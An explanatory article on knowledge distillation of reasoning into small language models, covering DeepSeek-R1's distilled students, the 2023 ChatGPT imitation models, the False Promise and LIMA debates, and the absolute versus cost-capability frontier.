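# Distilling reasoning into small models and whether it advances the capability frontier

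## Distillation, reasoning traces and two meanings of the capability frontier

Distillation means training one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Researchers developed it to shrink models that were too slow or expensive to run. Since January 2025, developers have also used it to transfer reasoning. Small language models trained on the written-out reasoning of stronger ones have matched, and sometimes beaten, the best models' mathematics and programming scores from some months earlier. Whether this advances AI or makes existing ability cheaper depends partly on what "the frontier" means and partly on how developers make these models.

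### How developers build a reasoning model

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, developers adjust these numbers until the network predicts trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code well. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but is not yet good at answering questions. All later training is called post-training. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict example answers token by token, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and a reward signal makes the good ones more likely.

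Most of the cost of training a model goes to pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account, because the Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit behind the Olmo models, publishes every stage of its work. Its 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, with 47 days for pretraining and 9 for post-training. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million.

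The final model in that pipeline writes a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that comes before the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the difference a trace makes with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model that wrote no trace answered "sugar cube" and then made up a justification for each line. A reasoning model considered pencils, coffee beans and candles, checked each against the clues, and chose the coffee bean. The trace is ordinary text, so anyone who can read it can train another model on it.

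Models can pick up this habit without human examples. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from the base model of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program can check. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, reasoning first and answer second. An attempt earned reward for a correct final answer and for keeping to the format, and nobody graded the reasoning itself. The training algorithm then compared each attempt with its siblings:

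$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, "std" is the standard deviation, and $A_i$ is the attempt's advantage. Training makes the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens of attempts with a negative advantage less probable. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 follow the required format, each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 fail in the same way, they get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This kind of training can therefore help with a problem only if the base model already solves it occasionally. For that reason, researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct, alongside ordinary accuracy.

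The experimental model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students, over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model's traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, although no rule required length, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" often as it rechecked its steps. Its output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. The released model, DeepSeek-R1, added example traces, more fine-tuning and a second round of reinforcement learning, which made it much more useful in general but raised its AIME accuracy only slightly, to 79.8%. Guo and colleagues attribute much of the success to the base model, whose pretraining text contained so much mathematics and code that the model could already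 produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

### What a student learns from

The idea of fitting a small model to a large one's predictions goes back to work by Buciluă and colleagues in 2006. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its present name and standard form, which uses the probabilities a trained network assigns to wrong answers. An ordinary training label identifies a photograph only as a BMW. A trained network also assigns a small probability to a garbage truck and a far smaller one to a carrot. The ratios between these probabilities carry information about which things resemble each other, so the small model, or student, trains on the whole set of probabilities, called "soft targets".

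Many of the interesting probabilities are tiny, and Hinton and colleagues enlarged them with a setting called temperature:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The network's raw score for class $i$ is $z_i$, the resulting probability is $q_i$, and $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. In an example from Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper*, a model gives a picture a 30% chance of showing a dog and a 0.5% chance of showing a car, a ratio of 60 to 1. At $T = 2$ that ratio shrinks to its square root, a little under 8 to 1, and the car's probability begins to have a noticeable effect on the student's training.

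In a test on handwritten digits by Hinton and colleagues, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was trained to match the large network's soft targets, the probabilities it assigned to each digit. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the network that made 146 errors was trained without any of the usual protections against memorising its examples. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images, and after they corrected one parameter, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned to recognise a 3 from the probabilities the large network assigned to 3 for images of other digits.

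In speech recognition, they distilled ten models into a single model the size of one of them, and the student again came close to its teacher without matching it. The student classified 60.8% of sound frames correctly, compared with 61.1% for the ten models' averaged predictions and 58.9% for a single model trained the ordinary way.

A language model also chooses among classes, which are the tokens in its vocabulary, at every position in the text. To distil it, a student can either match the teacher's probabilities at each position or train on text the teacher has written, as it would on text written by a person. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, tried both on machine translation. Training on the teacher's text worked, even though it replaces a distribution over possible sentences with one sentence. In their German–English data, the teacher's chosen translation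 carried on average only 1.3% of its total probability. Their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality.

The choice of method also determines which models can be teachers. Matching probabilities requires access to the teacher's internals. Training on text works even with closed commercial models, because it only requires querying them, with or without permission. DeepSeek also used this method to pass R1's reasoning to smaller models, fine-tuning them on R1's traces.

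### The fine-tuning loss on teacher traces

A loss is the number that training tries to make small. For supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's traces it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{J_n}\log p_\theta\!\left(y^{(n)}_j \,\middle|\, x^{(n)},\, y^{(n)}_{<j}\right)$$

There are $N$ training examples. In example $n$, $x^{(n)}$ is the problem and $y^{(n)}$ is the teacher's response, which contains both the trace and the final answer and is $J_n$ tokens long. Token $j$ of that response is $y^{(n)}_j$, and $y^{(n)}_{<j}$ is all the tokens before it. The student's parameters are $\theta$, and $p_\theta(\cdot)$ is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the problem and the response so far. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the minus sign turns the sum into a penalty. The penalty for a token is 0.69 if the student assigned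 it a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if the student assigned it 1%.

Pretraining uses essentially the same formula on different text. When the teacher's probabilities are available, a weighted sum over the whole vocabulary, $\sum_k q(k)\log p_\theta(k)$, replaces the logarithm for each token. Here $q(k)$ is the teacher's probability for token $k$ at that position, and $p_\theta(k)$ is the student's. Training on this sum also teaches the student which other tokens would have been reasonable.

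This loss ignores whether the answer is right. A trace that ends in a wrong answer influences the student as much as a good one, which is why the choice and filtering of traces matters so much. A second weakness is that during training the student always continues from the teacher's text. In use, it has to continue from its own, and an early mistake can make the rest go wrong. Practitioners call training on teacher-written text off-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token, commonly with a loss called the reverse KL.

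### Two frontiers

People use "the frontier" to mean two things, and a good cheap model can advance one without advancing the other. The absolute frontier is the best performance any model reaches on a task, at any cost. The cost-capability frontier is the set of models that no other model beats on both cost and performance. In a hypothetical example, five models, A to E, each have an average cost per problem and a score on a mathematics test. A developer then trains a small model, F, on traces generated by E.

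| Model | Cost per problem | Score | On the cost-capability frontier before F? | And after F? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.01 | 30% | yes | yes |
| B | $0.05 | 50% | yes | no |
| C | $0.20 | 45% | no (B is cheaper and better) | no |
| D | $0.50 | 70% | yes | no |
| E | $2.00 | 85% | yes | yes |
| F (new student) | $0.04 | 72% | – | yes |

F makes a large practical difference. Someone who needed 70% had been paying 50 cents a problem and now pays 4. Three of the five older models are no longer worth using on this test. But the absolute frontier is still E's 85%, and a problem that only E could solve still costs two dollars. Any model that sets a new top score automatically joins the cost-capability frontier, because no other model performs better, but a model can change most of that frontier without raising the top score.

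"Cost" in the table means the cost of use, not what the developer spent on training. A small model that writes very long traces may cost more per problem than its size suggests. Both frontiers are also specific to a task. To compare models across tasks, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fit results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to a single scale of capability. They define the frontier as the models that were the most capable at their release. They acknowledge that one number cannot really capture what a model can do. This is a serious limitation for a student trained only on mathematics, which may be near the top on competition problems but poor at recalling facts.

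The usual view is that distillation only makes existing capabilities cheaper. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it "cannot be directly used to advance state-of-the-art model capabilities" because it needs an existing teacher. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) similarly argued that distillation cannot improve the largest models because it needs a better, larger teacher.

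This seems right for a student that copies a single teacher, and it fits the digit and speech experiments. But the teacher does not have to be larger. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes pipelines at several leading developers in which the teachers are the same size as the student. These teachers are copies of one base model, each given extra reinforcement learning in a single domain. The teacher is not always "better" either. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that the student can end up ahead in self-distillation, where teacher and student share an architecture. The word "directly" also leaves room for a developer to distil first and then continue with reinforcement learning.

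### Algorithmic progress and four questions

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods or data that lowers the compute (the amount of calculation) needed to reach a given level of performance, or raises performance at a given amount of compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to pretrain a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. For AI capabilities more generally, *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates of the yearly reduction in compute from 3-fold to 60-fold, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on any one estimate.

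Compute-equivalent gain measures a single improvement on that scale. It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement. If a model with a new technique performs as well as one trained without it on five times the compute, the gain is 5. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the gain from the same technique can change with the scale of training and with the older method chosen for comparison.

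Davidson and colleagues applied the measure to distillation. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, roughly matched ChatGPT, which they estimated had taken ten times as much compute to train. The fine-tuning therefore gave a gain of about 10 and used about 2.5% as much compute as Orca's original training. Neither figure includes the compute that went into GPT-4.

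Orca's case already raises most of what one needs to ask about any distilled model:

1. Which frontier moved? A new top score and a cheaper route to an old one are different achievements, and a headline about a small model "beating" a large one may describe either.
2. How broad was the gain? A jump on competition mathematics may come with no change, or a loss, in factual knowledge or everyday usefulness.
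3. Did the student pass its teacher? The fair comparison is with the model that wrote the traces, on the same test. If the student did pass it, one has to find out whether distillation was responsible or some later training.
4. What did the teacher cost, and who paid? The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think learned from about 2.3 million traces by two other developers' models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). The Allen Institute did not have to pay for training either of them.

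## Imitating ChatGPT in 2023 with Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala

In the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, several academic groups made the first widely noticed attempts to copy a leading language model on a university budget. OpenAI had not released ChatGPT's parameters, but anyone could collect its answers. Meta had given researchers LLaMA, a family of base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and the groups fine-tuned it on text from OpenAI's models.

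### Three chatbots for a few hundred dollars each

The first of the three was *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), from Stanford. The researchers took 175 human-written instructions with answers and gave them as examples to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the same generation as ChatGPT. It generated 52,000 similar instructions with answers for less than $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on these took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, five student authors preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. Alpaca also wrongly named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it was only until 1974.

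LMSYS, a team from several universities, released *Vicuna* (2023) later in March. Its training data came from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their ChatGPT conversations, so the team did not have to pay OpenAI for the answers. Fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 of these conversations took a day and cost about $300. In its announcement, the team estimated that Vicuna reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, and this was the figure people repeated.

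LMSYS based its claim about Vicuna's quality relative to ChatGPT on 80 questions. OpenAI's newer model, GPT-4, marked each answer out of ten, and Vicuna's marks added up to 638 against ChatGPT's 693, or 92%. LMSYS put an asterisk on the claim and called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". A ratio of marks is also a poor measure of ability. In a separate comparison, plain LLaMA, with no fine-tuning, scored 513 to Vicuna's 694. By the same arithmetic it had 74% of Vicuna's quality, although base models often fail to follow instructions. The team also noticed that GPT-4 was not very good at marking mathematics and code, which were among Vicuna's weak subjects.

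Koala, from Berkeley, was cheaper still, at under $100 for six hours of training. In *Koala*, Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained the model on ChatGPT dialogues and other public datasets, then had about 100 online workers compare the models' answers. The workers rated Koala's answers at least as good as ChatGPT's in more than half of the cases. A version trained only on ChatGPT's text did slightly better than the one trained on all the data, which surprised the team. They also noticed Koala inventing facts in a very confident tone, and wondered whether small models learn the style of large ones before learning to be as accurate.

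All these prices leave out most of the cost. Vicuna's cost table lists 135,000 chip-hours for pretraining the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. Meta had paid for that pretraining, which at $2 per chip-hour would cost $270,000, or 900 times as much as the fine-tuning. OpenAI had paid to build ChatGPT, and its terms of use prohibited training competing models on ChatGPT's outputs.

### The False Promise experiments

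By May 2023 many people in the technology industry believed that closed models would soon have no advantage. Koala's five authors and three colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) by training a series of student models on ChatGPT's answers. The base models were GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion). They trained the students on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data. Most of the data came from about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, and the rest came from a public collection of ChatGPT answers and from chat servers where people shared a ChatGPT bot.

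About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, again without knowing which model wrote which. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the students' ratings stopped improving early on as the researchers added more imitation data.

The results were much worse on tests with known answers. The researchers used three: MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects; Natural Questions, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia; and HumanEval, in which a model writes short programs. On all three, students trained on broad ChatGPT conversations did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. Training on more conversations did not improve the scores, but using a larger base model did.

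The scores on Natural Questions show how bad the trade could be, and they include a second kind of training data that did work:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 synthetic questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Crowd workers often could not tell the student from ChatGPT, or preferred the student, but it scored at least a quarter lower than its base model on factual questions.

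### Why the raters missed it

The students had copied how ChatGPT writes. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the student with the most imitation data did so 81% of the time. The ceiling is about 83%, because when ChatGPT's first answer contained a list, its second answer to the same prompt did too about that often. The length of the students' answers had no useful relation to the length of ChatGPT's before training, but closely matched it afterwards. GPT-4 judged the tone to be authoritative in 57% of LLaMA's answers and at least 98% of the students'.

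Gudibande and colleagues give an example in which ChatGPT and the student answer a question about two reinforcement learning methods. Both open with an overview, list the differences and end with a summary. ChatGPT's list is mostly right, while every difference on the student's list is wrong. Only someone who knew the subject would notice, and the crowd workers were paid about $15 an hour to judge prompts on all sorts of subjects. The researchers had also removed coding questions from the human test because crowd workers could not judge them reliably. This was sensible, but it removed one of the areas where a gap between the models would have been easiest to detect.

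When GPT-4 replaced the human raters, it showed the same pattern, with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT. This raises doubts about Vicuna's 90% figure, which was based only on GPT-4's scores.

### Narrow imitation worked

People who cite this work often leave out the last row of the table, which shows the effect of training on synthetic data modelled on Natural Questions. The researchers took ten question-and-answer pairs from that benchmark and showed ChatGPT five at a time, asking for similar new ones, until they had 6,000. Training on these closed 7 points of the 11-point gap on Natural Questions between the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA and ChatGPT, and 5 points of the smaller model's 14-point gap. The researchers concluded that copying one specific behaviour is far more feasible than copying everything ChatGPT can do.

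It is less clear what the student learned. Six thousand questions about singers, films and sports teams are unlikely to have contained the answers to many of the test questions. Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match, and the models saw no worked examples at test time, so some of the gain probably came from learning to reply with a bare name or date, and some of the loss in the middle row from learning to chat. If so, the narrow data mostly helped LLaMA produce facts it already had. That would still be useful to someone who wants a cheap question-answering system, and it fits the researchers' view that fine-tuning is a lightweight way to get a model to extract its own knowledge.

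### Style from fine-tuning, ability from the base model

Gudibande and colleagues inferred from these results that a model's capabilities come mainly from pretraining. LLaMA was pretrained on about a trillion tokens, while the largest imitation set had 150 million, so the imitation set was unlikely to supply the missing knowledge. They suspected that imitation training might even do harm, since training a student to give answers it has no basis for teaches it to guess. They advised the open-source community to build better base models.

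The same month, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this view the "superficial alignment hypothesis" in *LIMA*. The hypothesis is that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which format to use with people. If that is right, very few examples should be enough. The researchers fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, mostly chosen from online forums or written by hand, with no chatbot as teacher. Human raters judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer it to a model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. In a separate test on a smaller LLaMA, training on up to 16 times as much data did not improve the scores ChatGPT gave its answers.

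LIMA's evidence consists of preferences, a kind of evidence that had just proved misleading. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) checked LIMA's evidence by training one copy of Llama 3, a later base model from Meta, on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to primary-school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics copy 46.5%. When OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the two sets of answers, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24% of the time.

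They also sorted the errors into formatting and reasoning mistakes. Formatting mistakes nearly vanished after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning mistakes kept falling as the data grew to thousands of examples. So the hypothesis describes chat style well but mathematics badly. It may fit better if later training is split into fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In a test on a model with 1 billion parameters, *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) found that a little fine-tuning was enough to teach the form of an answer, and that reasoning improved during the reinforcement learning that followed.

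Part of the dispute comes from the word "capabilities", which nobody had defined. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose to measure how much information one has to add to a model before it does a task well:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

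Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score and $\theta$ the model's parameters. $P_\theta$ is a program that can use the model, and its length, $\text{len}(P)$, includes any training examples, new parameters or prompts it needs. $C$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target. The hypothesis is that $C$ is small for many hard tasks once one has a pretrained model. Nobody can compute the shortest program, but the length of any program that reaches the target is an upper limit on $C$. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found programs as small as 151 kilobytes that gave strong results.

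They also found that getting the best performance out of a model that had only gone through pretraining could take a program of megabytes or gigabytes, while far shorter programs reached the same level after post-training. This matters for distillation because it means post-training can make a large practical difference even where the ability was, in some sense, already there.

### Orca and training on explanations

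Researchers at Microsoft took up the "false promise" argument directly in June 2023. Gudibande and colleagues had written that broad imitation would need far more data, of higher quality and greater variety. In *Orca* (2023), Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues replied that one could get such data by asking the teacher to explain itself. They took questions from a large public collection of tasks and added instructions such as to think step by step and justify the answer. They collected about 5 million responses from ChatGPT and 1 million from GPT-4. Orca started from the same LLaMA as Vicuna, which makes the two easy to compare:

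| Model | BIG-Bench Hard | AGIEval |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 23.3 | 29.3 |
| Orca | 49.7 | 41.7 |
| ChatGPT | 48.9 | 47.2 |

BIG-Bench Hard is a set of reasoning puzzles that earlier language models found difficult, and AGIEval draws on admission and professional exams. These tests have right answers, so a model can't score well just by sounding confident. Orca's result is therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that imitation transfers only style. But Orca did not advance the absolute frontier, since GPT-4 scored 67.4 on BIG-Bench Hard.

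It is uncertain how much of this came from the explanations, because Orca also trained on millions of examples, compared with Vicuna's 70,000 conversations, and many of Orca's training tasks had the same form as the tests. The test questions mostly supply the material to reason about, so they barely test how many facts the student knows.

A later experiment on models that operate websites provides cleaner evidence. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports that the student's success rate fell from 41.5% to 33.6% when the researchers removed the reasoning from the teacher's examples and kept the actions. It fell further, to 24.4%, when they let the teacher think for longer. They suspect that the teacher then did more of its reasoning out of sight and wrote only summaries, leaving the student less to learn from.

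### Short answers and weak base models

The flat curves of 2023 seem to have had a good deal to do with the content of ChatGPT's answers, which gave conclusions and little of the work behind them. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the effects of different mathematical training data on the same model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which initially scored 16.5% on AIME 2024. Training on 100,000 ordinary worked solutions lowered the score to 6.5%, while training on 114,000 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces raised it to 50.2%. The problems in the two sets also differed, so the length and style of the solutions may not account for all of this very large gap.

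Long traces also make style harder to separate from ability. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that a model distilled from R1 uses connecting words and human-sounding expressions about as often as R1 does. In 2023 this would have counted as imitating style, but a model that learns the habit of stopping to check a calculation will catch some of its errors and score higher.

The base model mattered just as much. Qwen2.5 scored 57.1% after Ye and colleagues trained it on only 817 carefully chosen problems and solutions. An older Qwen model of the same size and design scored 10.0% after training on the same examples. Its pretraining had included a smaller amount of good mathematics and code. Gudibande and colleagues had already written that more capable base models could close the gap. By January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 distilled models, such base models were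 available for free.

Other parts of the critique still apply because they did not depend on LLaMA or on short answers. Raghavendra and colleagues fooled a newer judge with a newer model, so a preference score is still weak evidence that a student can reason. Gains in one subject still do not guarantee gains in another. The R1 traces that tripled Qwen2.5's AIME score lowered its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 48.0% to 42.9%, although the 817 examples raised it to 66.7%. A trace can also pass on only the facts it contains, which may be why VibeThinker-3B, a much later small model, reasons far better than it recalls facts.

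## The DeepSeek-R1 distilled models of January 2025

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 along with six smaller models trained on R1's reasoning traces, all available for anyone to download. Four were built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and two on Meta's Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion. Alibaba and Meta had already paid for the pretraining, and DeepSeek paid to develop R1. Compared with the 2023 models that imitated ChatGPT, the distilled models had better base models and a teacher whose outputs included its reasoning.

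### 800,000 examples and plain fine-tuning

The dataset, described in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*, has 804,745 examples. About 395,000 are mathematics problems, 211,000 are coding problems, and about 10,000 each are science and logic problems. The other 178,000 are general tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. The average mathematics example is about 6,100 tokens. The whole dataset contains 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 30 times as much text as the largest set in the False Promise experiments.

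DeepSeek generated the reasoning examples by having its model attempt each problem several times and keeping only the correct attempts, a procedure called rejection sampling. When a simple rule could not check an answer, DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3, its general chat model, to compare the answer with a reference. It also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, because they were hard to read. Many of the general examples came from V3's own fine-tuning data. Creating the dataset took about 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000, on top of the cost of training the teacher.

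DeepSeek then fine-tuned each starting model on this data for two or three passes. It did no reinforcement learning afterwards, although the researchers expected it to improve the students substantially. They wanted to show what distillation could do by itself.

The starting models differed in training as well as size. The two smallest Qwen students began from versions specialised in mathematics, and the largest Llama student began from a version that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Size therefore explains only part of the differences between the students.

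### The students' scores

In the table, MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, GPQA Diamond is a 198-question subset of GPQA, and LiveCodeBench consists of recent programming-contest problems. The last column gives each model's estimated rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. GPT-4o was OpenAI's main chat model in 2024, and o1-mini was the smaller of its first reasoning models.

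| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |
| o1-mini | 63.6 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 53.8 | 1820 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
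| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Student, Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |

The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME and had a higher Codeforces rating, but did much worse on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. The 32B student beat o1-mini on everything except Codeforces. Five of the six students also beat the mathematics scores of o1-preview, the model with which OpenAI had introduced this kind of reasoning only four months earlier. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) lists those scores as 44.6 on AIME and 85.5 on MATH-500. No student matched o1-preview's GPQA score of 73.3 or the AIME score of 79.2 that OpenAI's full o1 model had reached in December 2024, so the students did not advance the absolute frontier.

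No student beat R1 on any of these tests. When the 70B student answered each AIME question 64 times and gave its most common answer, it scored 86.7%, the same as R1 with majority voting.

DeepSeek sampled the traces from an unfinished version of R1, after the first of its two rounds of reinforcement learning. This teacher scored 74.0 on AIME, slightly above the 32B student's 72.6. As a step towards the finished R1, DeepSeek then fine-tuned its own 671-billion-parameter base model on the same 800,000 examples, and the result scored 78.1. It beat its teacher by about one AIME problem, perhaps because rejection sampling had removed the teacher's mistakes, but scored half a point lower on MATH-500. AIME scores also depended heavily on the base model, ranging from 28.9 to 78.1 after fine-tuning on the same examples.

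The 32B student is a twentieth of R1's size, so it needs far less memory and can run on much cheaper hardware. It saves proportionally less computation, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. The 7B and 14B students save more computation but are less accurate.

### Reinforcement learning without a teacher

DeepSeek tested whether the Qwen model could do as well through reinforcement learning alone. It trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science. With 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question, the model made over 5 million attempts. It averaged 58.45% on the four tests scored in percentages, compared with 71.55% for the distilled model. The largest gap was on AIME, where it scored 47.0% and the distilled model scored 72.6%.

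The first of the researchers' two conclusions was that distilling a strong model into a small one works very well, while a small model that relies on reinforcement learning needs enormous computing power and may still do worse. This follows fairly directly from the result, although the comparison doesn't count the reinforcement learning needed to train R1 itself.

DeepSeek's second conclusion was that distillation is economical, but that going "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. This fits the usual view that distillation depends on an existing teacher, but the 32B experiment doesn't test the claim about base models and scale. DeepSeek's early attempts to train models with 7 and 16 billion parameters by reinforcement learning alone give that claim some support. These models began to repeat themselves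 as their answers grew longer, and they made no meaningful progress on AIME, while larger models did. But small models can sometimes improve this way. In another DeepSeek experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version.

### Mistral's much smaller gap

Five months later, Mistral made the same comparison with its own models and found almost no difference (*Magistral*, 2025). It trained one version of its 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3 on traces from a larger Mistral reasoning model, and another by reinforcement learning alone.

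| Test | DeepSeek: distilled | DeepSeek: reinforcement learning | Mistral: distilled | Mistral: reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 72.6 | 47.0 | 65.4 | 65.8 |
| MATH-500 | 94.3 | 91.6 | 93.2 | 95.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 62.1 | 55.0 | 63.4 | 68.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.2 | 40.2 | 52.2 | 46.4 |
| Average | 71.55 | 58.45 | 68.55 | 69.10 |

Across the nine results Mistral reported, the distilled model averages slightly higher than the model trained with reinforcement learning, at 60.71 against 58.91. Much of that lead comes from two majority-vote scores, and the reinforcement learning model is ahead on the four tests that DeepSeek used. The comparison is most fairly called a draw, with distillation better at code and reinforcement learning better at science.

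Most of the disagreement between the companies comes from their reinforcement learning results. Mistral's reinforcement-learned model averaged over 10 points higher than DeepSeek's, while its distilled model averaged only 3 points lower. Mistral had made several changes to the standard algorithm, including removing the penalty for diverging from an earlier copy of the model and letting unlikely tokens gain probability faster, so that rare but useful reasoning steps could become more common.

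Mistral also selected its problems by difficulty, starting with 699,000 mathematics problems and keeping 38,000 that were neither too easy nor too hard. It first screened them with an ordinary model. Because that model would have rejected many hard problems as unsolvable, Mistral then trained a better one by reinforcement learning and used it to screen the whole collection again. A model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail, so this kind of selection could make a large difference.

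The starting points and teachers differed too. DeepSeek used a base model with no post-training, while Mistral's 24B model already scored 32.2 on AIME before its reinforcement learning. Mistral's teacher scored 73.6 on AIME, lower than R1, so its student had less to learn from. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, warn that open reasoning models often differ in several such respects at once, which makes it hard to trace a performance gap to one cause. Still, Mistral's result is good evidence that DeepSeek's first conclusion depended on its recipe for reinforcement learning. A third version of the Mistral model, trained with distillation and then reinforcement learning, averaged 72.65, higher than the other two versions.

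### A thousand traces

DeepSeek did not test whether its student models needed 800,000 examples. Within weeks, two academic groups showed that about 1,000 could improve a model's reasoning substantially. Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace for each. They discarded badly formatted questions and those that either of two Qwen models could already solve. From the rest they picked 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring questions with long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which would cost about $14 at $2 per chip-hour.

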